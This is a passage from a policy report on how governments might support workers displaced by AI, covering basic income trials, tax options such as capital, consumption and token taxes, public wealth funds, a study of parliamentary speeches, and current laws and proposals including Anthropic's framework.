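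A universal payment can also decide elections once people are used to it. In 2016, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, halved the state's dividend after oil revenue collapsed. He was trailing badly when he dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won on a promise of much larger payments. Dunleavy then cut the budget deeply, including funding for the state university, and opponents began a campaign to remove him. Paying nearly every voter made the dividend popular but did not protect it from a shortage of money, and in 2025 it was $1,000, less than half of what it had been ten years earlier.

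### What no trial can show

A UBI for a world without enough work would be permanent, national and funded by taxes, and many of its recipients would have no jobs to return to. No trial has combined all of these. Finland's came closest, because the state paid for it and chose unemployed people from all over the country, but it lasted only two years, while Finnish employment was rising.

People behave differently when they expect the money to stop. By the time of the survey, Kenyan villages on the two-year payment had received as much money as the long-term villages, but their businesses had grown less. In the OpenResearch trial, people took more steps to find a job in the final year, and the gap in employment seemed to narrow. A permanent payment might therefore reduce work more than a three-year one. American lottery winners earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, according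 to a study that Corinth and Mayhew cite, although lottery players may not be typical.

A national scheme could change wages, prices and ideas about whether adults ought to work, which a trial with 1,000 recipients spread over two large regions cannot do. Employers might have to pay more for unpleasant jobs, as farmers in the Kenyan villages did, and would then have more reason to automate them. But recipients' spending would also create demand, as it may do in Alaska.

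Donors paid for the American and Kenyan trials, but taxpayers would pay for a national UBI. People on good wages would pay more in tax than they received, so the scheme would not make them richer and might give them less reason to work. Some of its very large cost would also fall on people who never wanted it.

The last difference matters most for AI. OpenResearch recipients used the money to top up their wages when American unemployment was mostly under 4%. The $12,000 a year they received is below the 2025 US poverty line of $15,650 for a single adult. The trials therefore cannot show how people would live on the payment alone, or whether they would cope better than Marienthal's villagers did.

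The usual objection to a UBI, that recipients work less, would also be weaker at 20% unemployment than at 4%. Economists count a fall in work as a cost because the economy loses what those people would have produced. But if ten people wanted each job, someone else would take the place of a recipient who quit, and the economy would lose very little. Most trials in rich countries, however, have found little lasting gain in well-being, and higher unemployment would not improve that.

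### Universal or targeted support

The practical case for a UBI is that it covers everyone. A graduate, a freelance translator and a clerk whose benefits have run out would all be paid, and officials would not have to decide whether AI was to blame. People would not need to apply, so an application process could not leave three-quarters of them without payment. A UBI would also pay the majority who still have jobs, which by Moene and Wallerstein's reasoning should make it easier to pass.

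*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI can eventually do every essential task. Output then depends on machines, and almost all income goes to whoever owns the computers and robots. Insurance that replaces a share of past wages is no use when there are hardly any wages. The paper concludes that the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are a UBI paid from taxes on capital, or "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share of the machines themselves. The argument is strong if AI can eventually do every essential task, but much weaker if it does a fifth of the work, because most income would still come from jobs.

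At that stage, targeted support gives far more to the people who need it than a universal basic income (UBI) does. In the United States now, 62 of every 100 adults are working or looking for work. At 20% unemployment, about 12 of those 62 would be jobless. A budget of $30,000 a month could pay those 12 people $2,500 each or pay all 100 adults $300 each. Higher taxes on people with jobs could recover much of what a UBI paid them, but only if voters accepted those taxes.

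If AI displaces office workers next, they may also prefer unemployment insurance to a flat payment for everyone. Someone who earned $80,000 a year probably has a mortgage based on that income. Insurance at half pay would provide $40,000 a year until it ran out, compared with $12,000 a year from a basic income set at that level.

People who put work first would spend the money on jobs instead, and the trials of paid work in Bangladeshi refugee camps and in Marienthal support their view. But long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they retired, so part of what unemployed people miss may be a socially acceptable reason for not working. A UBI might provide one if everyone received it, but no trial has been long enough or large enough to show whether it would.

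Some supporters of basic income distrust the technology companies that now back it. Writing for the Basic Income Earth Network, Mureithi (2026) worries in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that these companies could use a guaranteed payment to buy public acceptance while a few people keep the ownership and the profits. A small UBI could have that effect, since it would relieve the worst poverty but leave recipients dependent on whatever the next parliament decided to pay.

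The same danger applies to unemployment insurance with no time limit, which Belgium was unusual in offering. Its government passed a two-year cap in 2025, and the first claimants lost their benefits in January 2026, when about one Belgian worker in sixteen was unemployed. If long-term joblessness became common, many more voters would have a reason to defend such benefits, but the people funding them would also have to pay more.

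## Paying for support when wages shrink

Rich countries raise most of their tax revenue from people's pay. If AI moved national income from workers to the owners of machines, governments would collect less from the same output just as more people claimed support. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the tax base may erode when the need for redistribution is greatest.

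### The squeeze

Suppose a country has an income of 100, and its government takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income. These rates are illustrative, but they raise close to the 25% of output that American governments collect.

| | Before | After a ten-point fall in the labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 50 |
| Tax on wages at 30% | 18 | 15 |
| Tax on capital income at 15% | 6 | 7.5 |
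| Total revenue | 24 | 22.5 |

A rise in unemployment from 4% to 20% would have this effect if output and everyone else's pay stayed the same, because one worker in six would lose their wage. Tax revenue would fall by 1.5% of output, which is about 6% of the revenue collected before. In the United States, where output is nearly $32 trillion a year, the loss would be roughly $480 billion. The government could make up the loss by raising the tax on capital income from 15% to 18%. Without a tax increase, income would have to grow by almost 7% to restore the old revenue.

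The US federal budget relies heavily on taxes on wages. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that payroll taxes will raise $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2026 and the corporate income tax $404 billion. Payroll taxes take about 14 cents of each dollar of wages, before any income tax, while the corporate tax takes about 11 cents of each dollar of domestic profit. Shareholders also pay tax on dividends and capital gains, but often years later and at lower rates. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that payroll taxes apply only to human labour, so a firm that replaces a worker with software may also cut its tax bill.

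Governments could raise taxes on the remaining wages, but only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

λ / (1 + ελ),

where λ is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people change their working hours when their take-home pay changes. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 40% when it is 50%, and 18% when it is 20%. A ten-point fall therefore leaves the limit well above what governments now collect. But reaching it would mean taking more than three-quarters of every wage, and voters would rebel long before that.

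### What support would cost

The American labour force is about 172 million people, so 10% unemployment means about 17 million without jobs. Paying each of them $24,000 a year would cost about $410 billion, slightly more than the corporate income tax raises.

A basic income of $12,000 a year for every adult would cost far more. The United States has 349 million people, according to CBO, and roughly 270 million of them are adults, so the gross cost would be about $3.2 trillion a year, well over half of federal revenue. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that giving every person $15,000 would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

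The net cost is smaller because many people would return the money in tax. At 10% unemployment, about 155 million people would have jobs. If their taxes rose on average by as much as they received, only the other 115 million adults would gain, at a cost of $1.4 trillion. Many of those adults are pensioners, and perhaps 55 million of them would get nothing extra if the government counted the payment as part of their Social Security pension.

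| Support in the United States | People who gain | Cost a year | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 for each unemployed person, at 10% unemployment | 17 million | $410 billion | 1.3% |
| The same at 20% unemployment | 34 million | $830 billion | 2.6% |
| $12,000 for every adult, gross | 270 million | $3.2 trillion | 10% |
| The same, if workers repay it in tax | 115 million | $1.4 trillion | 4% |
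| The same, if pensions also count towards it | About 60 million | $0.7 trillion | 2% |

Even in the last row, a basic income costs more than targeted support that is twice as generous. The net figures also understate the problem, because the government would still have to raise the full $3.2 trillion before paying it out. That would take a flat tax of about 13% on all personal income. An adult with the average income, about $95,000, would break even. Most people earn less than that, so most would gain, and under the median-voter model they should support the tax.

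Governments can borrow to get through a recession, but they need a lasting source of revenue to support people through lasting unemployment. The United States is starting from a weak fiscal position. Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) reports the largest deficit in five years, a debt above $40 trillion and record spending on interest. Supporting 10% unemployment with borrowed money would increase that deficit by about a fifth.

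### Would growth pay the bill?

Dynan and colleagues used four 30-year scenarios to test how much growth would help the federal budget. They started from CBO's long-term projection, in which federal debt rises from 101% to 175% of output, and added faster productivity growth from AI. They assigned no probabilities to the scenarios.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Jobs | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the projection |
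|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | No change | Everyone, in proportion | 39 points lower |
| 2 | 0.5 points | No change | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| 3 | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 | The richest fifth | About 49 points lower |
| 4 | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

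The fourth scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second but reduces the debt by no more, because tax rates on capital are lower. Dynan and colleagues estimate that investors would pay about 10% on new investments that only just cover their cost, and about 28% on unusually high profits and on income from existing assets. Assuming an even split between the two kinds of income, and allowing for evasion, they arrive at an overall rate of 15%. If the extra income in the fourth scenario were instead a mixture of wages and profits taxed at 25.9%, the rate the richest fifth of households pay on their income as a whole, the debt would be 94 points lower.

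Growth helps the budget in these scenarios mainly because spending doesn't keep pace. In the first, 30 of the 39 points come from programmes growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from extra revenue. Pensions already being paid rise with prices, for example, so pensioners would fall further behind workers. But for decades Congress has kept revenue, and most spending outside the big pension and health programmes, roughly stable as a share of output. If it kept doing so, much of the improvement would disappear.

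The scenarios also leave out the cost of any new support, and the worst of them adds only two percentage points to unemployment. Their growth figures still allow a rough comparison of revenue with cost. In the fourth scenario, output is 9% higher after ten years and 35% higher after thirty. At the present size of the economy, taxing the extra income at 15% would raise about $430 billion a year after ten years and about $1.7 trillion a year after thirty. At 10% unemployment, the first sum would just cover $24,000 a year for each unemployed person, and the second would cover it four times over.

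Growth could eventually pay for generous support for the jobless, but the government would also need that money for hospitals, pensions, defence and the existing deficit. If unemployment rose to 10% in three years but the growth took ten years, the government would have to borrow or raise taxes in the meantime. Faster growth would probably also raise interest rates, making borrowing more expensive.

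### Taxing capital and profits

The most direct response is to tax capital more. In the two-rate budget, raising the tax on capital income from 15% to about 23% would replace the lost revenue and pay $24,000 to each person out of work at 20% unemployment. That is a large increase, but the new rate would still be lower than the 30% tax on wages.

Governments could raise some of the money by changing existing taxes. Dynan and colleagues cite the legal scholar Zachary Liscow, who would raise the top income tax rate and the corporate tax rate back to earlier levels. He would also end the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains in an asset's value from before they inherited it. Unlike a wealth tax, these changes would not require officials to value every fortune each year.

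The main objection to raising taxes on capital is that they discourage investment, and so slow the growth that is supposed to pay for support. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between two kinds of profit. The *normal return* is the minimum that persuades someone to invest, so taxing it reduces investment. *Rents* are profits above that minimum, such as those earned by a monopoly or an owner of scarce land. A government could in theory tax rents at close to 100% without reducing investment.

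It's hard to tell monopoly profits from returns on risky investment. A company that earns 50% on a successful AI model may be a monopolist, or its investors may have backed nine failures to find one success. A tax system that took all the gains and refunded none of the losses would discourage further investment.

Profits from AI may also be too small at first to compensate displaced workers. Jackson and Kanik model a single company that controls AI. When AI starts to replace workers, the company's profit grows more slowly than displaced workers' losses, so even taxing all of that profit could not compensate them. The government would also have to tax the engineers and others whose pay AI raises. Later the profit becomes large enough to cover the full compensation. This result supports taxing well-paid workers as well as companies early on, though the model assumes that higher taxes do not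 make anyone work less.

Capital can also move abroad, and Dynan and colleagues expect this to reduce the revenue from a higher rate unless governments coordinate. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American groups from its main cross-border rules. Many of the biggest AI companies are American. Land and finished data centres can't move, so taxes on land, property and electricity are harder to escape. Growiec and colleagues point out that meters already measure electricity use. However, they cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so such taxes could pay for only part of the support.

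### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. In their model, markets are competitive, tax rates stay constant, the government pays everyone the same amount, and people differ only in productivity and initial wealth. Under these conditions, a consumption tax has the same effect as a wage tax combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. A 25% tax on purchases, for example, cuts what a dollar can buy by a fifth, whether the dollar came from a salary or an inheritance. Because the rate stays constant, the tax doesn't favour spending now over spending later, so it doesn't discourage saving and investment as a tax on capital income does.

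Consumption is also a large tax base. Americans consume about two-thirds of national income, or some $21 trillion a year. If a tax applied to all of it, a 2% rate would fund $24,000 for each unemployed person at 10% unemployment, and a 15% rate would cover the gross cost of the $12,000 basic income. Actual rates would have to be higher because of exemptions and evasion.

The usual objection to a consumption tax is that poorer people spend a larger share of their income and so pay a larger share of it in tax. A basic income funded by a 15% consumption tax would buy only about $10,400 worth of goods at pre-tax prices, but anyone who spent less than about $79,000 a year would still be better off. Retired people living on savings have a stronger objection, because they paid income tax when they earned the money and would pay tax again when they spent it.

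The political difficulty may be greater. The United States is unusual among rich countries in having no national value-added tax (VAT), the sales tax that European governments collect at each stage of production. Dynan and colleagues suggest exempting moderate amounts of spending, so that the tax falls mainly on large owners of capital. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that major economic shifts have led to new kinds of tax before, including the income tax and VAT, though sometimes after a delay.

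A consumption tax also fails if the owners of AI hardly consume. Korinek and Lockwood describe a second stage in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they produce. The government then has to tax AI's capital directly and decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4% a year. This result holds only if a government could still collect taxes from whoever controlled nearly the whole economy, which the theories of lost leverage put in doubt.

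### Taxing robots, computing and tokens

A tax on AI is appealing because the firms that gain from replacing workers would pay for the workers' support. A government could tax robots, the computing hardware that runs AI, or tokens, which are the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure and bill for use. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, sets out a three-stage audit system to enforce them.

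Korinek and Lockwood think the design of an AI tax should depend on who uses the AI. A tax on a household's robot cleaning service or chatbot subscription is a consumption tax, which countries with VAT could collect easily. A tax on a factory's robots, however, makes production more expensive and discourages investment. They would therefore exempt business use as long as people remain the main consumers. That is sound advice for raising money efficiently, but the tax would miss most of the AI that replaces workers.

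Others want to tax businesses' use of AI to slow the replacement of workers. In the earlier example of a $40,000 worker and a $30,000 AI system, a 33% tax on the system makes the two equally expensive. If the system's price halved, the tax would have to rise to 167%. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, accepts that steering technology towards raising the incomes of the lowest earners can be efficient, since redistributing money afterwards is costly. But he argues that steering becomes less effective as labour becomes less important to the economy.

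Governments could make workers cheaper to employ instead of making machines more expensive. Dynan and colleagues calculate that abolishing US payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15%. Doing so would cost the government $1.8 trillion a year, more than four times as much as supporting the unemployed at a 10% unemployment rate.

The revenue from an AI tax is uncertain. A 10% tax on AI sales would raise $410 billion only if those sales reached $4.1 trillion, about an eighth of current American output. Dynan and colleagues add that the government would have to define what counts as an AI company, or work out how much of any company's profit came from AI.

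Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to fade even if AI becomes enormously important. In their September 2026 model, production needs both physical capital, including computers and robots, and thinking, which either people or AI can do. Capital and thinking can't replace each other. AI's contribution grows faster than people's, and each input earns roughly what it adds to output.

If some essential tasks still need people, AI becomes so plentiful that its share of income shrinks towards zero, while wages keep a stable share. If AI can do every essential task, computers and robots are the scarce input and earn nearly all income. In both cases AI software earns very little in the long run, so a tax on its use would eventually raise little. The tax could raise more in the early years, when AI software might earn a good deal.

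This result depends on AI software becoming cheap. If only two or three companies had the best AI models, they might keep prices high for a long time, and the economic model does not include monopoly power.

Growiec and colleagues favour taxes on capital. They also discuss a proposal by Larsen and colleagues to auction tradable permits to build robots and computing capacity, and to share the proceeds among citizens. Companies would have to buy permits before building, which would make the charge harder to evade.

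Growiec and colleagues rank taxes on capital above taxes on consumption, the reverse of Korinek and Lockwood's order, because the two teams measure different things. Growiec and colleagues look for the policy that reduces inequality most. They do not model how much people choose to save, so their model cannot show how much a capital tax would discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood include that effect but assume that a government can collect a very high consumption tax. When they cap the consumption tax, the best policy also taxes capital income.

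### Owning a share of the machines

The public could own part of companies through a *sovereign wealth fund*, a pool of investments that belongs to the state, instead of taxing their profits. Dynan and colleagues give three reasons to prefer ownership to a higher tax. A new Congress can cut a tax rate more easily than it can give away shares. People may regard a dividend as income they own rather than a handout. And companies try to reduce their taxes but want to increase payments to shareholders, who would now include the public.

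Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance against the loss of wage taxes. If AI takes over much of the economy, the shares pay well just as revenue from those taxes dwindles. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares pay little, but taxes on wages still bring in most of the revenue.

The drawback is the size of the fund needed. At a return of 4% a year, paying out $410 billion a year would take a fund of about $10 trillion, almost a third of annual US output, and paying for the full basic income would take about $81 trillion. Norway's fund, the best-known example, is worth about $2 trillion for fewer than 6 million people, but the country has been investing oil revenue in it since 1996.

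Waiting also makes the fund less useful. Investors who expect AI to be hugely profitable bid up the price of AI shares, so a government that buys later pays a price that already includes the expected profits. Part of the rise happens before companies sell shares to the public. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that privately held firms' share of American corporate capital grew from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Buying into such firms early would let the public share in the gains, but some of them would fail, and each failure would be politically embarrassing.

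The government also has to find the money to buy shares. If it borrows, it gains only if the shares return more than the interest on its debt. It could instead require companies to pay a one-time tax in shares, but it would then have to decide which companies count as AI firms. Politicians might be tempted to use the fund's shareholder votes to protect jobs in their own districts or reward their friends. Dynan and colleagues warn that rules meant to keep a fund passive could weaken over time.

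Individual accounts would give the shares to citizens directly. They could range from a claim on the national fund that people couldn't sell and that would turn into a pension in old age, to ordinary shares that each young adult would receive and could sell at any time. People would probably value ordinary shares more, but some would sell early or invest badly. Growiec and colleagues argue that the holdings must not be transferable, because otherwise a few owners would end up with the shares again. They add that a cash payment funded by a tax on capital would keep reducing inequality only if it grew in line with capital income. Capital owners would have a reason to lobby for smaller increases in the payment, whereas shareholdings can rise in value without anyone voting for an increase.

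Neither accounts nor funds could pay for support if unemployment rose suddenly, but a country could start either now and enlarge it later. Dynan and colleagues suggest modest stock purchases, or a law that starts them automatically once capital's share of income passes a set level.

### Countries that buy their AI from abroad

These calculations all assume that a government can tax the people who gain. A country with no large AI companies may not be able to. Suppose that in the two-rate budget, firms pay foreign AI suppliers the ten points of income that workers lose. The country's own income falls to 90, and its revenue is 21 instead of 22.5. To pay for the same support at 20% unemployment, it would have to tax its remaining capital income at 29% instead of 23%. Local owners of capital would then be taxed more heavily even though the gain went abroad.

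That is the worst case, in which the suppliers charge as much as the workers used to cost. If several suppliers competed, or if firms could run free models on their own computers, AI would cost less than the workers did. The savings would go to local firms and customers, whom the government could tax. For these countries, competition between AI suppliers may matter more than taxing the suppliers.

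Growiec and colleagues point out that under foreign ownership, inequality within a country can fall because the richest owners live elsewhere, even as the country as a whole becomes poorer. A government that watched only its inequality figures could think it was doing well.

Consumption taxes are the easiest for these countries to use, because they apply to whatever residents buy, wherever the AI behind it runs. Many already have VAT. Several have also taxed the local revenue of foreign technology firms, but Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Growiec and colleagues also discuss making companies contribute to a public fund according to their sales in a country, so that moving their headquarters would not help them avoid contributing.

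Countries can also buy shares in foreign AI companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares on average, so Norwegians already gain when American technology companies do. Poorer countries have no such savings, and their exports of call-centre and office work are exposed to AI. Korinek argues that the challenge of distributing income is most severe between countries. American voters could force their government to tax American AI companies to support displaced American workers, but displaced call-centre workers in Manila cannot vote in the United States.

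## What parliaments and governments are proposing and enacting

Politicians have so far spent little time on how to support displaced workers or whom to tax. When they talk about AI and jobs, they mostly talk about getting more AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches by members of 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Only 5,317, about one in 285, linked AI to work.

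### What 33 parliaments talk about

The two political scientists used lists of AI terms in many languages to pick out 19,411 speeches. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, classify each speech in its original language by whether it linked AI to work, whether the speaker saw a threat or an opportunity, and what responses the speaker wanted, up to two per speech. They did not give the model the speaker's party.

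To check the results, the lead researcher coded 538 speeches by hand and agreed with the model on whether they were relevant in 97.8% of cases. A second person coded 190 deliberately difficult speeches and agreed on 85.8%. The model was somewhat less accurate at identifying which response a speech called for, and these errors matter most for rare responses. If it mislabelled 1% of calls for investment as calls for compensation, those errors would account for about a quarter of the calls for compensation it found.

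| Response | Share of all responses | What speakers mostly meant |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | National investment, help for firms and public services to adopt AI |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright and creative work, then protection against job losses |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees, then AI research talent and schools |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support, then shorter working hours |

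Protecting workers against displacement made up 27.2% of the regulation category, or about 6% of all responses. Compensation was mentioned 125 times in more than three years, with about 80 of those mentions on income support and 45 on shorter hours.

The share of parliamentary speeches that dealt with AI and work is small, but it tripled from 0.19% in 2023 to 0.57% in early 2026. Over the same period, the share of speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%.

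Parties of all kinds gave AI and work similar attention but described the issue differently. Among speeches that took a clear view, roughly nine in ten from the radical left called AI a threat to work, and their usual remedy was regulation. Greens also leaned towards seeing a threat but called for investment about as often as regulation. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally but still favoured investment overall. Liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats described AI as an opportunity in 80 to 86% of their speeches and as a threat in about a third.

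The radical right sided with the conservatives. Workers exposed to robots in western Europe have moved towards radical-right parties, yet these parties want their countries to adopt AI faster. Chueri and Törnberg think national competitiveness and the fear of falling behind fit the radical right's usual message better than workplace regulation does. The parties' voters may not notice the mismatch while most of them blame trade and immigration for their insecurity.

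Parties in government were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of investment than opposition parties of the same type. The study cannot show that taking office causes the optimism, but if it does, an opposition party that campaigns on AI job losses may drop much of that message after it wins.

### Why the speeches may not predict what governments do

Almost no members of these parliaments represented large numbers of people who had lost their jobs to AI. Chueri and Törnberg accept that visible job losses could change the pattern by strengthening demands for compensation, hardening the left's opposition to AI, or giving the radical right a new cause.

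The pandemic is a good reason to expect such a change. Politicians rarely discuss emergency spending before an emergency. Nothing American legislators said in 2019 suggested they would add $600 a week to every unemployment benefit, but Congress did so within weeks of the first shutdowns.

The 2.3% figure also understates support for compensation, because the data leave out members who call for longer unemployment benefits without mentioning AI. If AI did cause mass joblessness, much of the argument might take place in ordinary debates about benefits and pensions.

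Parties may continue to disagree even if their preferred remedies change. They have fitted AI into positions they already held, and 15% unemployment would not make conservatives comfortable with workplace regulation. Conservatives would probably choose kinds of support they already accept, such as tax cuts and temporary benefits.

### What is law and what is only talk

Brookings sorts the options into four groups. *Brakes* slow the replacement of workers without discouraging AI in general, *steers* influence the choices of employers and workers, *buffers* soften the loss of a job, and *shifts* change the role of paid work or who owns wealth. The table uses these groups and includes measures that governments adopted for other reasons but could expand.

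| Group | Law or programme | Bill or resolution | Speech, study or commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Illinois bans AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals | State bills to reserve work for teachers, media workers or truck drivers; a federal pause on new data centres | South Korea's president tells a car union that it must adapt to robots |
| Steers | Singapore gives people who take approved AI courses free use of paid AI tools | New York bills to tax firms that replace workers or deny them subsidies | New York's governor appoints a commission on AI and work |
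| Buffers | Singapore pays up to S$6,000 to lower- and middle-income workers who lose their jobs | New Jersey bills for a right to retraining; 52 weeks of US unemployment benefits | A foundation backed by Paul Ryan proposes work-based aid |
| Shifts | US investment accounts for newborns; a rural basic income pilot in South Korea | A 32-hour US week; a federal job guarantee | A British minister raises the idea of basic income |

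Most of the laws are small, and most of the large measures are still bills or speeches.

### Limits on automation

American states have limited automation mainly in health care, education and creative work. California law defines community college faculty as human and stops companies from advertising AI products with titles that belong to licensed health professionals. Oregon bars the same practice for nursing titles. In 2024 California began requiring human judgement in sensitive decisions that algorithms help to make, such as whether a health insurer pays a claim. Brookings notes that states with quite different politics have since copied this "human-in-the-loop" rule.

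Rules that require a human to make each decision protect patients better than they protect jobs. If an insurer employs 100 doctors to review claims, and AI prepares the decisions so well that each doctor can approve five times as many, the insurer can dismiss 80 of them and still comply. A ban on replacing a whole occupation saves more jobs, but only in that occupation, and legislators tend to protect occupations that are organised or easy to sympathise with. Under 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and Brookings found that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionised.

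Unions can also negotiate limits on AI, as Hollywood's screenwriters did after a long strike in 2023. South Korea widened its strike law in March 2026 to cover management decisions that affect working conditions, which may let unions strike over automation. Hyundai's union had already said that no humanoid robot would enter the carmaker's factories without the union's agreement.

China has gone further through its labour tribunals. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when a major change in circumstances makes it impossible to carry out. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published a model case about a mapping company that had automated its data collection and dismissed an employee. The arbitrators decided that adopting AI was the company's own business choice, so the dismissal was unlawful. A Hangzhou court ruled similarly in the case of a worker who had refused another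 post at 40% less pay, a decision publicised in spring 2026.

China is not a democracy, but a democracy could adopt the same rule without spending public money. Like other job protections, though, the rule would not help people firms never hire, who so far seem to be most of those affected.

Economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, whose work Anthropic cites, give a reason to slow automation without stopping it. They point out that displaced workers often cannot borrow enough to live on while they move to a new occupation. Firms do not consider this hardship when they automate, so automation can happen too fast even if everyone would eventually benefit. A government could slow it for some years while people adjust, and stop intervening once they have. The argument fails if people have no other work to move into, because a delay would then only postpone the loss.

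Any country that slows down alone also risks losing business to countries that do not. American states face a further obstacle because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The federal pause on new data centres that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 would be much less targeted, slowing every use of AI, including those that help workers.

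### Steers, buffers and shifts

A government that wants to tax firms for replacing workers with AI has to know which firms do it. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make companies disclose layoffs caused by AI. Since March 2025, New York's compulsory layoff notices have asked employers whether AI or automation contributed. Bloomberg found early in 2026 that none of about 160 companies had ticked that box. The firms may have had other reasons for their layoffs, but they also have little to gain from admitting that AI played a part.

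New Jersey has introduced the most bills for a right to retraining, according to Brookings. A federal version predates the pandemic and has stalled.

Other governments mostly help workers to use AI. Britain aims to give 10 million workers free AI training by 2030. In January 2026 its investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the *Financial Times* that people were talking about some form of basic income for workers in industries that AI disrupts, but this was not government policy. Since 2021, German law has let works councils, which represent employees inside firms, bring in an expert when an employer introduces AI. In December 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz's cabinet moved in the opposite direction from a basic income, approving a plan to replace Germany's basic benefit for jobseekers with a stricter one that penalises people more heavily for refusing work.

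Singapore and Taiwan devote more of their parliamentary debates to AI and work than any other country in the 33-parliament study. Singapore's government gives firms large tax deductions for spending on AI and pays for workers to learn to use it. Its payment for jobseekers, which began in 2025, lasts at most six months and requires recipients to look for work or train. The scheme relies on new jobs being available, which is a reasonable expectation in a country with about 2% unemployment.

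South Korea's pilot is the closest any national government has come recently to an unconditional income. It pays every resident of about ten rural counties 150,000 won (roughly $100) a month in local vouchers for two years. The government aims to stop these counties from emptying, but the pilot also gives officials a working payment system.

### Congress after the midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, attributes this partly to their focus on affordability and the economy, the top two issues for registered voters in an AP-NORC survey. From January 2027 they can bring the Senate Democrats' bill on unemployment benefits to a vote. President Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.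 Senate Republicans can also block most bills, because ending debate there usually takes 60 of the 100 votes.

A divided government can still extend unemployment benefits. In June 2008, when unemployment was 5.6%, George W. Bush signed a 13-week extension that a Democratic Congress had passed. But the economy was in recession then, and a Republican president might find it easier to refuse if output were growing.

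Opposition to a UBI crosses party lines. *Conservatives Demonized UBI as Programmable Currency. Then They Proposed Exactly That* (Santens, 2026) describes RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, launched as a counter to UBI. Paul Ryan, the former Republican Speaker of the House, sits on its advisory board. Ryan's foundation has also proposed pilot schemes called RISE, which tie aid to work. Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects that the pilots would control how people spend the money and check on them weekly. Prominent figures in both parties already have a work-based alternative to offer, while no campaign for a UBI has yet won over either party.

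### Anthropic's plan

The most detailed plans for mass joblessness come from AI companies. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists nine ideas from outside experts, without endorsing them all. They include $10,000 a year for employers who take on a trainee, and an aid programme for workers displaced by AI, starting at about $700 million a year. At 10% unemployment, that would come to about $41 a year for each jobless American. The list also includes faster permits for data centres and power lines, which would benefit Anthropic whatever happened to jobs.

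By June 2026 Anthropic had a framework of its own, which ties its proposals to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, partly funded with shares in AI companies | Wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for keeping staff, easier entry to licensed occupations |
| About 10% | Unemployment benefits that lengthen automatically in every state | Aid for the worst-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out and newcomers who cannot find work |
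| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support that moves towards the same amount for everyone | Possibly a basic income, public investment funds and new taxes; more public spending on care and teaching |

Anthropic wants the accounts set up first because they need time to grow. A $1,000 deposit earning 5% a year would be worth about $1,280 after five years and $2,400 after 18, so the company accepts that the accounts cannot replace a lost wage. The United States already puts $1,000 into an account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. Anthropic would extend such accounts to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and let them withdraw money to retrain or move.

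The monthly payments at 10% unemployment would fill the largest gap in American unemployment insurance by covering graduates who have never had a job. Moving towards equal payments in the highest tier would be harder to sell. Someone who used to earn $80,000 might start with benefits of $40,000 a year, and someone who earned $30,000 might start with $15,000, but both would end up with, say, $24,000. The office workers whom AI might displace, who vote more than most people, would lose the most.

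Anthropic also says that at about 10% unemployment it would support rules to manage how quickly firms displace workers, as long as the rules apply to every company. Its framework refers only to displacement and the rollout of AI, although Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes this position as conditional support for slowing AI development.

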